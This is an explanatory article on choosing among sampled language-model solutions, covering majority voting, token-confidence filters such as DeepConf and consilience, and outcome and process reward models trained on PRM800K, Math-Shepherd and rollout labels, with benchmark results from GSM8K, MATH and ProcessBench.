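Over all 10,000 samples, the most common answer was right on 43.0% of the problems for the 8B model and 60.2% for the 70B model. Voting was already almost this accurate for both models with 256 samples.

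Voting can therefore lower accuracy on most problems and still raise the average. If a model gives the right answer in 10% of attempts and a particular wrong answer more often, voting lowers accuracy on that problem by up to 10 percentage points. If the right answer is the most common one, at 40%, voting raises accuracy by up to 60 points. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that for small models, a vote over 64 attempts did worse than a single attempt on most problems in a hard science benchmark.

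It would help to know in advance which problems to vote on. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) proposes a gate that decides whether to take a vote, whereas most earlier work only adjusted the number of attempts. But the two most obvious cues, agreement among a few attempts and the model's uncertainty over its tokens, both failed in the backfire study. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that strong agreement is informative but far from reliable. In one setting, with graduate-level science questions, the consensus was right only 59% of the time even in the fifth of runs with the strongest agreement.

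Another approach is to rearrange the input before each attempt. Li and Li had Qwen3.5-4B sort lists of 16 words and shuffled the list each time. This left the accuracy of single attempts essentially unchanged but raised that of a 16-attempt vote from 57.4% to 78.5%, because the model no longer kept making the same mistake. Shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions gave no detectable benefit on two fresh sets, so the method seems to help only when errors depend on how the input is arranged.

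### Proofs, programs and unfinished solutions

Counting votes requires answers that can match. Two correct proofs of a theorem, or two correct programs, will hardly ever be identical, so every candidate gets one vote and the pick is random. With proofs, all the attempts may also reach the conclusion stated in the question while only some of them prove it, so agreement on the conclusion does not show which are correct.

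Hariri and colleagues describe a general rule that covers such cases. It scores each candidate by its average similarity to the others,

(1/N) × Σ u(candidate, other),

where u is a measure of similarity. If u is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, this is plurality voting. A softer measure can compare texts, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of N, and two programs can look alike although only one of them works. A system can also ask a language model which response agrees best with the rest. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, this method's accuracy fell from 87.3% with 8 attempts to 85.7% with 64, while ordinary voting rose from 89.4% to 91.0%, according to Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*.

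Unfinished prefixes have no answers to count, and how often the model takes a step doesn't show how likely that step is to succeed. In the multiplication example, the model started by adding up seventeen 24s, which succeeded 20% of the time, as often as it started with 17 × 25 less 17, which succeeded 80% of the time. A program could complete each prefix several times and check whether the answers agree, but that takes many rollouts and has the same weakness as voting.

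### Confidence from token probabilities

Confidence signals require neither matching answers nor a second model. The oldest is the total log-probability of a text, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Each term is zero or negative, so adding a token never raises the total, and short texts are favoured. Dividing the total by the number of tokens gives the average log-probability. Suppose one solution has 50 tokens, each with probability 0.8, and another has 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9. The short solution has the higher total (−11.2 against −21.1), but the long one has the higher average (−0.11 against −0.22).

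Averaging reverses the length bias rather than removing it. Kang and colleagues found that average log-probability tended to rise with the length of a response. It also favoured responses that never reached an answer, often because the model had begun to repeat itself. Repetition is easy to predict, so the model gives it a high probability.

Their alternative, *self-certainty*, uses the probabilities of all V tokens in the vocabulary at each position, including those the model didn't write:

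self-certainty = the average over positions of −(1/V) × Σ log(V × p).

Self-certainty is zero when every token is equally likely and grows as the probability concentrates on fewer tokens. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a self-certainty of about 2.1. Unlike the other measures tested, it was almost unaffected by the length of the response.

On MATH, with 64 attempts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, choosing the attempt with the highest self-certainty gave 56.7%. That beat the first readable answer, at 49.1%, but not plurality voting, at 63.4%. Kang and colleagues therefore combined the two. They ranked the attempts by self-certainty and gave the attempt at rank r a vote worth

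(N − r + 1)^p.

With p = 0 this is plurality voting, and when p is large enough the top-ranked attempt decides alone. Suppose five attempts, from most to least certain, answer A, B, B, C and C. With p = 1 their votes are worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so B wins with 7 against 5 for A and 3 for C. Self-certainty alone would choose A, and plurality voting would tie B with C. The best setting raised accuracy on MATH from 63.4% to 64.1%, but p = 2 lowered it to 60.0%. Averaging the self-certainty of the attempts behind each answer reached only 32.9%, because an answer with one very confident attempt could beat an answer with dozens of attempts.

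### Filtering out the least confident attempts

A long solution can be confident on average and still contain a passage where the reasoning breaks down. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepConf, a method that measures confidence over shorter stretches. At each position, it takes the negative average log-probability of the few most likely tokens, which is high when one of them dominates. It then averages this value over the last 2,048 tokens, or over the least confident 10% of overlapping windows. It discards the less confident attempts and takes a confidence-weighted vote among the rest.

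The table compares a plain vote over 512 attempts with a vote among the 10% of attempts with the highest confidence over their last 2,048 tokens. All three benchmarks come from 2025 mathematics competitions.

| Model and competition | One attempt | Plain vote | Filtered vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME | 76.9% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO | 78.0% | 93.3% | 91.2% |
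| gpt-oss-120b, AIME | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, HMMT | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Nearly all the gain came from the filter. Weighting the votes by average confidence without discarding any attempts raised DeepSeek-8B's score on HMMT only from 69.6% to 69.9%. Filtering can also lower accuracy, as in the last row, which Fu and colleagues attribute to overconfidence on problems the model gets wrong. Keeping 90% of the attempts avoided that loss but also gave up most of the gains. HMMT and AIME have 30 problems each, so one problem counts for 3.3 points. The largest gain in the table is about four problems, and the rise to 99.9% is about one.

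The filter also needs a large pool of attempts. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that with 128 attempts, measures like DeepConf's hardly changed the result of the vote unless the filter kept only 10%. That strict filter left about 13 attempts to vote, compared with 51 in the original experiments, and it performed worse than it had there.

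DeepConf's clearest benefit is that it generates fewer tokens. The confidence of an attempt's weakest window can never rise as the attempt grows, so once it drops below the cut-off, the program can stop generating that attempt, which the filter would have rejected anyway. Fu and colleagues set the cut-off from 16 complete attempts and stopped sampling when one answer held 95% of the weighted vote. For gpt-oss-120b on AIME, this saved 84.7% of the tokens, and accuracy was 97.9%, compared with 97.1% for the full vote.

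### Confidence that comes late

Without a vote, these measures can do worse than picking at random. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (Kong, Hui and colleagues, 2026) used them to pick one attempt out of 64. On HMMT problems with gpt-oss-20b, a random pick was right 76.5% of the time, while the attempt with the highest self-certainty was right 68.0% of the time. On programming problems that gpt-oss-120b solved less than 20% of the time, wrong programs had higher average confidence than right ones. The highest scores also belonged disproportionately to wrong programs, so picking the highest-scoring program favors wrong ones.

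Kong and colleagues argue that confidence means different things at different times. At the end of a solution, it suggests that the reasoning has settled the matter. Near the beginning of a hard problem, it may mean that the model has committed itself to one approach without considering others. Their August 2026 score, *consilience*, is

late confidence − α × early confidence.

Usually, α is set to 3 and early and late confidence are measured over 20% of the reasoning, after skipping the first 5%. If one attempt has an early confidence of 9 and a late confidence of 11, its score is 11 − 3 × 9 = −16. Another that goes from 7 to 10.5 scores −10.5 and wins, although it is less confident at both ends, because with α at 3 the score mostly rewards low early confidence.

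On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems where plain voting doesn't help, consilience raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 65.7% with a random pick to 69.7%. Using only the last 20% of tokens gave 61.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, where an agent repairs software over many turns, using consilience to choose among 32 candidates for each large edit raised the share of solved tasks from 23.0% to 26.9% for gpt-oss-120b and from 65.3% to 67.3% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. The running time for Qwen3-Coder-Next rose from 8 to 18 hours.

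However, the signal is weak. On the hardest problems, it ranked a right attempt above a wrong one about 61% of the time, while average confidence did no better than chance. It also depends on which part of the output is measured. When Kong and colleagues included the final answer as well as the reasoning, gpt-oss-120b's score on LiveCodeBench fell to 62.2%, lower than picking an attempt at random.

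### Right answers in the minority

Voting fails when a wrong answer outnumbers the right one, and a signal that only confirms the majority can't help in those cases. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) uses an *inverse reasoning model*, which reads the problem and a proposed answer and predicts the reasoning that led to it. An attempt's score is the average log-probability that this model gives to the attempt's actual reasoning. Scoring needs no answer key, because the proposed answer comes from the attempt itself.

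Training the inverse model does require known correct answers. Korman sampled 32 attempts per problem from a small model based on Qwen3-0.6B and trained the inverse model to reproduce the reasoning of the correct ones. This training alone taught the inverse model to ignore the answer, so he added a penalty whenever the average log-probability of correct attempts did not exceed that of wrong attempts by a set margin.

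The tests used GSM8K and Countdown, a number puzzle like the Game of 24 but with a different target each time. Korman counted only problems with both right and wrong attempts among the 32, since no selector can make a difference on the others. On Countdown, the inverse model cut the selection error from 24.7% with voting to 3.1%. On GSM8K, it scored 76.5% against 75.4%, a difference within the noise. Splitting the problems by whether most attempts were right explains both results:

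| Problems | Number | Inverse model | Vote | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, right minority | 1,387 | 92.9% | 38.8% | 19.6% |
| Countdown, right majority | 2,096 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 81.6% |
| GSM8K, right minority | 141 | 38.3% | 19.3% | 21.7% |
| GSM8K, right majority | 331 | 92.7% | 99.7% | 84.8% |

When the majority answer was right, the inverse model added almost nothing on Countdown and did harm on GSM8K. On GSM8K, it corrected about 27 problems that voting got wrong, but got about 23 wrong that voting had right. Countdown also favors the method because its answer is a complete arithmetic expression, which reveals most of the solution. Korman thinks this explains much of the difference from GSM8K, where the answer is a single number. A few lines of code could check a Countdown expression without error.

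Li and Li (October 2026) analyze when a minority answer can still catch up. If the right answer has one vote, a rival has five and only three attempts remain, the right answer cannot win even if all three attempts produce it. In general, a trailing answer needs as many further votes as it trails by, plus one if the rival wins ties. Once fewer attempts than that remain, it can no longer win.

When the right answer appeared among 16 attempts but lost the vote, it had usually appeared early enough to win, but a wrong answer kept gathering votes. In 81% to 98% of these losses, depending on the models and tasks, the right answer could still have won when it first appeared. In one set of 553 such losses on multiple-choice questions, only 74 were already certain when the right answer first appeared, but 507 were certain before the last attempt.

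By the same arithmetic, voting can stop once the leader's margin over every rival is at least the number of attempts left, allowing for ties, because the result is then fixed. Stopping there saved 28% to 30% of the attempts without changing any output. In long votes, the saving approaches m / (1 + m), where m is the difference in probability between the two most likely answers. It can never exceed half. If the two probabilities are 60% and 20%, the saving is about 29%.

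Li and Li also tested whether a judge could pick out the right answer when it could no longer win the vote. They showed small models the answers and reasoning from the first 12 of 16 attempts, but not the vote counts. In 268 cases where the right answer could no longer win, the judges chose it 34% of the time, compared with 15% when they solved the question afresh. But in 819 cases where the right answer was leading, they chose a different one 29% of the time. Over all 2,000 cases, using the judges worked no better than adding four more votes.

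### Scoring only the frequent answers

A selector that overrules the vote must therefore still preserve the cases the vote gets right. The usual compromise is weighted voting, which multiplies an answer's frequency by a function of its score. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves that weighted voting can fail no matter how many attempts it has, even with perfectly accurate scores. Suppose the best answer scores 1 and makes up 20% of the attempts, while a mediocre one scores 0.5 and makes up 50%. If the weight equals the score, the best answer totals 0.20 and the mediocre one 0.25, so the mediocre answer wins when there are many attempts.

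Best-of-Majority uses frequency only to decide which answers are eligible, then picks the one with the highest score. Suppose that of 100 attempts, 45 give A, 30 give the right answer B, and the other 25 each give a different wrong answer. Suppose also that one of those 25 has the highest score. Voting returns A, and best-of-N returns the high-scoring wrong answer. With a cut-off of 10%, Best-of-Majority considers only A and B and returns whichever scores higher.

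Di and colleagues prove that, unlike voting and best-of-N, this method does not get worse as the pool grows, and it beat both in their experiments on mathematics problems. The number of attempts it needs is inversely proportional to the right answer's probability, so an answer that the model gives 1% of the time needs on the order of a hundred attempts. The cut-off must also be below the right answer's share of the pool, which nobody knows in advance, or the method will discard the right answer before scoring it. But if the cut-off is low enough to admit rare answers, the result again depends on how well the scorer can tell right answers from wrong ones.

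## Training a model to check each step with human labels

A developer can use problems with known answers to train a separate model that scores solutions, then apply that model to problems without an answer key. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) did this with an outcome reward model (ORM) and created the GSM8K problems for the purpose.

"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on written solutions, sampled 100 new solutions to each training problem, and labeled each one by whether its final answer was right. A second model, the verifier, learned to predict that label after every token. On test problems, the program sampled 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest verifier score. When both models had 6 billion parameters, this method slightly outperformed a single answer from a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter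 model.

Cobbe and colleagues stopped training the generator after two passes through the data, because further training made its solutions too alike and lowered their coverage. The verifier worked better when it predicted correctness after every token than when it did so only at the end, perhaps because this led it to judge the reasoning instead of memorising answers. However, a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse. The researchers took this as a sign that the verifier often relied on coarse cues instead of checking solutions thoroughly.

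### Step labels on school problems

An outcome label doesn't show where a solution went wrong. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) tested whether labels on individual steps would train a better verifier. The researchers gave annotators a GSM8K problem, its reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to find the first step with a major mistake. Every step before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. After removing about 20% of the data, mostly from annotators who often disagreed with others, the researchers had labels for 1,560 solutions.

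The researchers trained a process reward model (PRM) on these labels and compared it with an outcome reward model (ORM). They used each model's scores to weight a vote over 96 solutions. They also had people check the reasoning behind the right answers.

| Method | Wrong final answers | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Vote weighted by ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
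| Vote weighted by PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two reward models did about equally well. The difference in their rates of flawed reasoning is much smaller than the disagreement between annotators. The ORM's rate is 0.6% if both annotators must find a mistake and 8.3% if one is enough. The PRM also started from the trained ORM's parameters, so it had learned from both kinds of label.

The ORM's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time but the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time, which helps to explain the near-tie. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally. They expect this to hold less well outside mathematics, where a bad process can more easily produce a good-looking result.

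### How OpenAI made 800,000 labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Its models, built on GPT-4, are long outdated, but its dataset, PRM800K, is still in use. The dataset contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems.

The researchers trained GPT-4 to write one step per line and hired people to label the steps. A step was positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if the case was ambiguous, as when a step was valid but a poor idea. New labelers first had to answer 30 screening questions, and the researchers checked some of their later work against reference labels.

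The PRM800K documentation includes one complete record. The problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, which is 40,000. GPT-4's solution has 16 steps and ends with 320,000. The labeler rated the first two steps neutral because they contain only a plan. In the third step, GPT-4 incorrectly factors 200,000 as 2⁹ × 5⁴, which equals 320,000, so the labeler rated that step negative. The remaining 13 steps have no label.

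Lightman and colleagues stopped the labeling at the first error for two reasons. First, it kept the comparison with the ORM simple. If a solution is correct, both kinds of label show that every step is right. If it is wrong, both show that it contains a mistake, and the step labels add only where the first mistake is. Second, it kept the amount of labeling work similar, since a person without an answer key must find the first mistake anyway to judge whether a solution is correct.

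The researchers mostly chose solutions that the current PRM rated highly but whose final answers were wrong, which they called *convincing wrong-answer* solutions. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these. Random solutions would have wasted much of the labelers' time on obvious errors. The researchers retrained the PRM several times during the project and used the latest version to choose the next batch.

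### One score from many steps

The PRM reads a solution once and, after each step, gives a probability r that the step is correct. Leaving neutral labels aside, training aims to maximise the sum, over all labeled steps, of log r for steps labeled correct and log(1 − r) for steps labeled incorrect. A rating of 0.9 therefore adds log 0.1 for a step labeled incorrect, which is much lower than the log 0.9 it adds for a step labeled correct. An ORM uses the same formula with one label for the whole solution.

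Best-of-N needs a single score for each solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities, which gives the probability that every step is correct if each step's probability assumes the earlier steps are correct. Ten steps at 0.97 each give a product of 0.74. If one of them falls to 0.50, the product drops to 0.38. Other systems use different rules, such as taking the lowest step score.

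The researchers tested the PRM on up to 1,860 sampled solutions to each of 500 MATH problems held out of training. They had trained the ORM on 100 random solutions per training problem, a set about ten times as large as the PRM's training set.

| Selector, with N = 1,860 | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Plurality vote | 69.6% |
| ORM | 72.4% |
| PRM | 78.2% |

The PRM picked a correct solution for 29 more of the 500 problems than the ORM did, and its lead grew with the number of candidate solutions per problem. Weighting a vote by the PRM's scores was not noticeably better than picking the highest-scoring solution.

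Since the two reward models learned from different solutions, this test cannot show how much of the lead came from the step labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with much smaller models, in which the large PRM took the place of the human labelers. They trained reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

- the large PRM's verdict on each step;
- the large PRM's verdict on the whole solution;
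- whether the final answer was right.

Training on labels for each step worked best at every training set size. Training on the large PRM's label for the whole solution worked better than training on whether the final answer was correct, because the PRM could reject solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. Labelling each step and labelling more accurately therefore both helped. However, the small models were trained on the large PRM's labels, and the differences might have been larger or smaller with human labels.

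The researchers used the same setup to test how to choose solutions for labeling. A random training set would need about 2.6 times as many labels to reach the same accuracy as one made up mostly of convincing solutions with wrong answers. Repeatedly retraining the model that chose the solutions, as the researchers had done for PRM800K, brought no further gain and made the process unstable.

### Recent exams in physics, chemistry and mathematics

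A verifier trained on MATH could fail on other kinds of problems, so Lightman and colleagues tested the methods on questions from recent Advanced Placement (AP) exams, taken by American high-school students for college credit, and from the AMC 10 and AMC 12 mathematics competitions. Each method chose among 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | Vote | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
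| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The PRM came first on every exam, although its lead over voting in AP Physics was only two questions. The ORM did worse than a plain vote on all three AP exams. All of these questions are still similar to those in MATH, with short, checkable answers that are reached by calculation.

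### Mistakes that a later step repairs

Labelling steps only up to the first error suits solutions that never recover from it. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that reasoning models often notice a mistake and correct it. Labels that end at the mistake can't teach a PRM to recognise the correction, and if a solution's score is the product of its step probabilities, it can't rise after a low-scoring step.

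Gan and colleagues train their model to make two estimates for each step. The *break* probability is the chance that the step spoils reasoning that was valid until then, and the *repair* probability is the chance that it fixes an earlier error. If v is the probability that the reasoning was valid before the step, the probability afterwards is

v × (1 − break) + (1 − v) × repair.

Suppose v is 0.90 and the next step contains a likely slip, with a break probability of 0.6 and a repair probability of 0.1. The new value is 0.90 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.37. If the following step appears to correct the slip, it might have a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.8, which raises the value to 0.86.

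With this chain of estimates, the model can also learn about earlier steps from the final answer, so most of the training data can be solutions with only an outcome label. The researchers used a random 20% of PRM800K and drew three such solutions for every one with step labels. In beam search, their model outperformed Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a widely used open PRM, by an average of 5.6%. Human labels from 2023 were thus still used in training in September 2026, though in smaller numbers.

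### Labeling steps by finishing the solution

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) removed the human labelers. It defines a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer, and labels each step as follows.

1. Take a solution to a problem with a known answer and cut it off after the step in question.
2. Have a model, the *completer*, finish the solution N times.
3. Compare the N final answers with the known one.

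The completions give either a hard or a soft label:

hard label = 1 if at least one completion is correct, otherwise 0

soft label = number of correct completions / N

The soft label is an estimate of the continuation value. With eight completions each, steps from the multiplication 17 × 24 might get these labels:

| Solution so far ends with | Correct completions | Hard label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
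| 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 | 7 of 8 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Write down seventeen 24s | 2 of 8 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 340 + 58, a mistake | 1 of 8 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 340 + 58 = 398 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The third step is wrong but gets a hard label of 1, because one completion corrected the mistake. More completions make this more likely. If a completer recovers from an error 5% of the time, the chance that at least one completion succeeds is 19% with four completions (1 − 0.95⁴) and 34% with eight.

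Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they labeled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With four completions from a 70-billion-parameter model, the hard labels matched the human labels 86% of the time. As the number of completions grew, hard labels matched less often and soft labels moved closer to the human ones. The researchers still trained with hard labels, which needed no changes to the usual training software, and saw no substantial difference between verifiers trained on hard and soft labels. The completer also worked noticeably better if it had been trained on the questions it was labeling.

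For the main experiment, they labeled about 440,000 solutions using eight completions per step. They then used the lowest step score to choose among 256 solutions to each of the 500 MATH problems.

| Generator | Vote | ORM | Math-Shepherd | Vote weighted by Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% | 45.2% |
| LLemma-34B | 44.2% | 43.7% | 46.0% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% | 48.1% |

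On the easier GSM8K problems, Math-Shepherd led the ORM by only 0.7 to 1.4 points, and combining it with a vote lowered its accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that step labels add less when solutions are short, which fits the near-tie Uesato and colleagues found on GSM8K.

An example from a Hungarian school exam shows the difference between the two verifiers. One solution gave the sum of six 18s as 90 instead of 108. The ORM scored this solution 0.84 and a solution with the right answer 0.73, so it ranked the wrong one higher. Math-Shepherd scored the faulty step 0.53 and some later steps 0.38, and selected the solution with the right answer.

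With LLaMA2-70B on MATH, Math-Shepherd also beat a PRM trained on PRM800K. But Math-Shepherd had four times as much training data, and its training solutions came from models similar to LLaMA2-70B, whereas the human labels in PRM800K were for solutions by GPT-4. The comparison therefore doesn't show that automatic labels are better than human ones.

### Verifiers that write out a check

The PRMs described so far score a step as soon as they have read it. A *generative PRM* first writes an analysis of the step and then judges it, which *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) summarises as "think" and "judge". Writing the analysis lets the PRM do intermediate calculations, just as a model solving a problem does better when it writes out its work.

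*GenPRM* adds code execution to this procedure. For each step, the verifier writes an analysis and a short Python script to test it. The system runs the script and returns the output to the verifier, which then answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the step is correct. The step's score is the probability the verifier assigns to "Yes". If the step claims that 17 × 4 = 58, the script prints 68, and the verifier can correct an analysis that missed the error. The verifier still decides what to test, so if it misreads the problem, its script will appear to confirm the misreading.

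To train it, the researchers needed written checks as well as labels. They started from the 7,500 MATH training problems and sampled between 32 and 128 completions from each step, using more on problems that the model seldom solved. Their label depends on how the step changes the success rate:

ratio = success rate after the step / success rate before it.

A step counts as correct if the success rate after it is at least 0.8 times the rate before it. A step that lowers the rate from 50% to 45% passes, with a ratio of 0.9, while one that lowers it from 50% to 30% fails, with a ratio of 0.6. Math-Shepherd's hard label would be 1 for both, because at least one completion succeeded. A larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote the analyses and scripts. The researchers also had a language model judge the steps, and discarded every solution in which its verdicts and the completion-based labels disagreed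 on any step. This removed about 51% of the candidates and left 23,000 training examples.

A conventional PRM always does the same amount of work on a given solution, but a developer can use more computation on verification when the verifier writes out its checks. *GenPRM* can check the same step several times and average the scores. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) describes another option, making the verifier continue a single check for longer.

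On ProcessBench, a test of how well models find errors in mathematical solutions, a GenPRM with 7 billion parameters and repeated checks outperformed a conventional PRM with 72 billion. A version with 1.5 billion parameters outperformed GPT-4o. A smaller model can therefore make up for its size by checking repeatedly, but the number of analyses grows quickly. Checking each step of a ten-step solution eight times takes 80 written analyses, and choosing among 16 such solutions takes 1,280, whereas a conventional PRM would read each solution once.

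### The price of a label

The main constraint on human labeling is skilled labelers' time. The labeler in the published PRM800K record spent 278 seconds on one solution. If that were typical, labeling 75,000 solutions would take about 5,800 hours. Harder mathematics would also require labelers who can follow it.

Using completions to label steps replaces human labeling time with computation. If each solution had five steps, labeling Math-Shepherd's 440,000 solutions would take nearly 18 million completions. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) derives step scores from a model trained only on outcome labels. For data collection and training together, the version that needed the least computation used about 39 times less than the Math-Shepherd procedure.

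Both kinds of label also relied on answer keys, although the finished verifier doesn't need one to select a solution. Math-Shepherd compares every completion with the known answer. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators a reference solution. Lightman and colleagues needed the key to find convincing solutions with wrong answers. Developers therefore have to train a verifier on problems with known answers and hope that it stays accurate on problems without them. The exam results suggest that it does for similar questions in neighbouring subjects.

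Completions can't be used to label steps in open-ended proofs, which have no final answer to compare. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead gets its step labels from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and uses them to train a verifier for proofs written in ordinary language.

*ScalePRM* (2025) instead trains generative PRMs without ground truth, by using more computation for verification when it creates the training data. One version gives only a verdict on each step, and another writes a justification before each verdict. Training without ground truth makes it possible to use problems whose answers nobody knows, but the labels can be only as good as the model that supplies them.

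## Qwen's tests of step-level reward models

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team reported trying Math-Shepherd's rollout labeling on a larger scale. They collected about 500,000 problems with known answers, sampled six to eight solutions to each, and ran eight completions from every step. They trained three PRMs with 7 billion parameters each, one on the resulting hard labels, one on the soft labels, and one on the human labels in PRM800K.

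Each PRM chose among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks, using the product of its step scores.

| Selector | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plurality vote | 66.2% |
| PRM, hard rollout labels | 65.5% |
| PRM, human labels | 64.9% |
| PRM, soft rollout labels | 64.4% |
| Coverage | 74.7% |

A perfect selector would have scored 8.5 points higher than the vote, but all three PRMs scored slightly lower than the vote. They roughly matched it on GSM8K and MATH but fell further behind on benchmarks less similar to those two, such as MMLU STEM, which covers science as well as mathematics.

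### Finding the first wrong step

A month earlier, members of the same team had released *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a more direct test of step checking. They had twelve open Qwen and Llama models solve problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training then used a reference solution to help find the first wrong step in each model's solution. Three people marked each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The researchers dropped any solution on which no three annotators agreed. In all, they discarded about 30% of the solutions and kept 3,400.

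In one of these solutions, the task is to find a whole number n from 0 to 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360 to get cos 208°. The third step then applies the rule cos θ = cos (180° − θ), which is false because the two sides have opposite signs, so the solution misses the right answer, 152. To pass this case, a model must name the third step, while for a solution without mistakes it must report that there are none.

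The final score, called F1, combines the accuracy a on faulty solutions with the accuracy b on sound ones:

F1 = 2 × a × b / (a + b).

A PRM that approves nearly every solution gets a low score under this formula. When Zhang and colleagues trained a PRM on Math-Shepherd's data, it found the first mistake in 4.0% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions and approved 95.0% of the sound ones. Its F1 was 7.7, whereas the ordinary average of the two rates is 49.5.

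Many of the first mistakes come early in the solution, but *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that guessing likely positions does no better than chance on ProcessBench. On faulty Omni-MATH solutions, the best positional guess would be right 22.5% of the time, while two fairly small judge models named the right step 33% and 32% of the time. On GSM8K, guessing reached 19.3% and the judges 52% and 48.5%.

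### Opposite rankings on the two tests

Zhang and colleagues next compared PRMs trained on labels from different sources. For one PRM, they used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge to label the steps in the same 860,000 solutions they had labeled using rollouts.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
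| Rollouts, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge model, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The last three rank in opposite order on ProcessBench and in best-of-8. Human labels gave a 16.4-point advantage on ProcessBench, while Qwen's rollout labels gave an advantage of only one point in best-of-8, where every PRM still scored below the vote. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data came last on both tests, so being bad at finding errors does not by itself improve best-of-8 results.

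The human labels helped most on hard problems. Although they covered only MATH, the PRM trained on them scored 50.7 on OlympiadBench, while the one trained on Qwen's rollouts scored 19.4. On the easier GSM8K, the rollout-trained PRM scored higher, 74.0 to 68.2.

Gan and colleagues found a similar reversal in September 2026 with newer models. Their PRM trained on human labels averaged 69.1% in best-of-N and 56.6 on ProcessBench, while a value model trained only on final answers averaged 73.9% in best-of-N and 37.6 on ProcessBench. The best-of-N comparison probably favours the value model, because they ranked solutions by the score of the last step, and the human labels, which come from PRM800K, stop at the first mistake.

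Zhang and colleagues recommend testing a PRM both ways, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) repeats that advice.

### Right answers with wrong steps

Why can a PRM choose fairly well and still be bad at checking steps? Part of the explanation lies in the solutions. Zheng and colleagues counted how many solutions with a right final answer contained at least one wrong step:

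| Source of problems | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% |
| MATH | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% |

Best-of-N counts a solution as a success if its final answer is right, even if its reasoning is wrong. Suppose two solutions contain equally serious mistakes, but one happens to reach the right answer. A PRM that detects both mistakes will score the two solutions about equally. A model that only predicts whether the final answer is right will score the one with the right answer higher, and so do better on the benchmark.

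Most PRMs also give these lucky solutions high scores. Zhang and colleagues tested how often PRMs located the mistake in the 521 ProcessBench solutions of this kind. On average across the four sources, the PRM trained on human labels located it 38.2% of the time, the published Math-Shepherd model 13.9%, and the team's own PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data 3.8%. Missing such mistakes doesn't lower a PRM's best-of-N score, so a good score can make the PRM look better at finding mistakes than it is.

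The third cause is that some PRMs often gave their lowest score to the final step, which contains the answer. Four published PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, did this in more than 40% of responses. If the lowest scores were spread evenly over an eight-step solution, the figure would be 12.5%. Neither the minimum nor the product of the step scores can exceed the lowest one, so the choice among responses depended mostly on how these PRMs rated the final answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that optimising PRMs for best-of-N had turned them into something close to outcome reward models.

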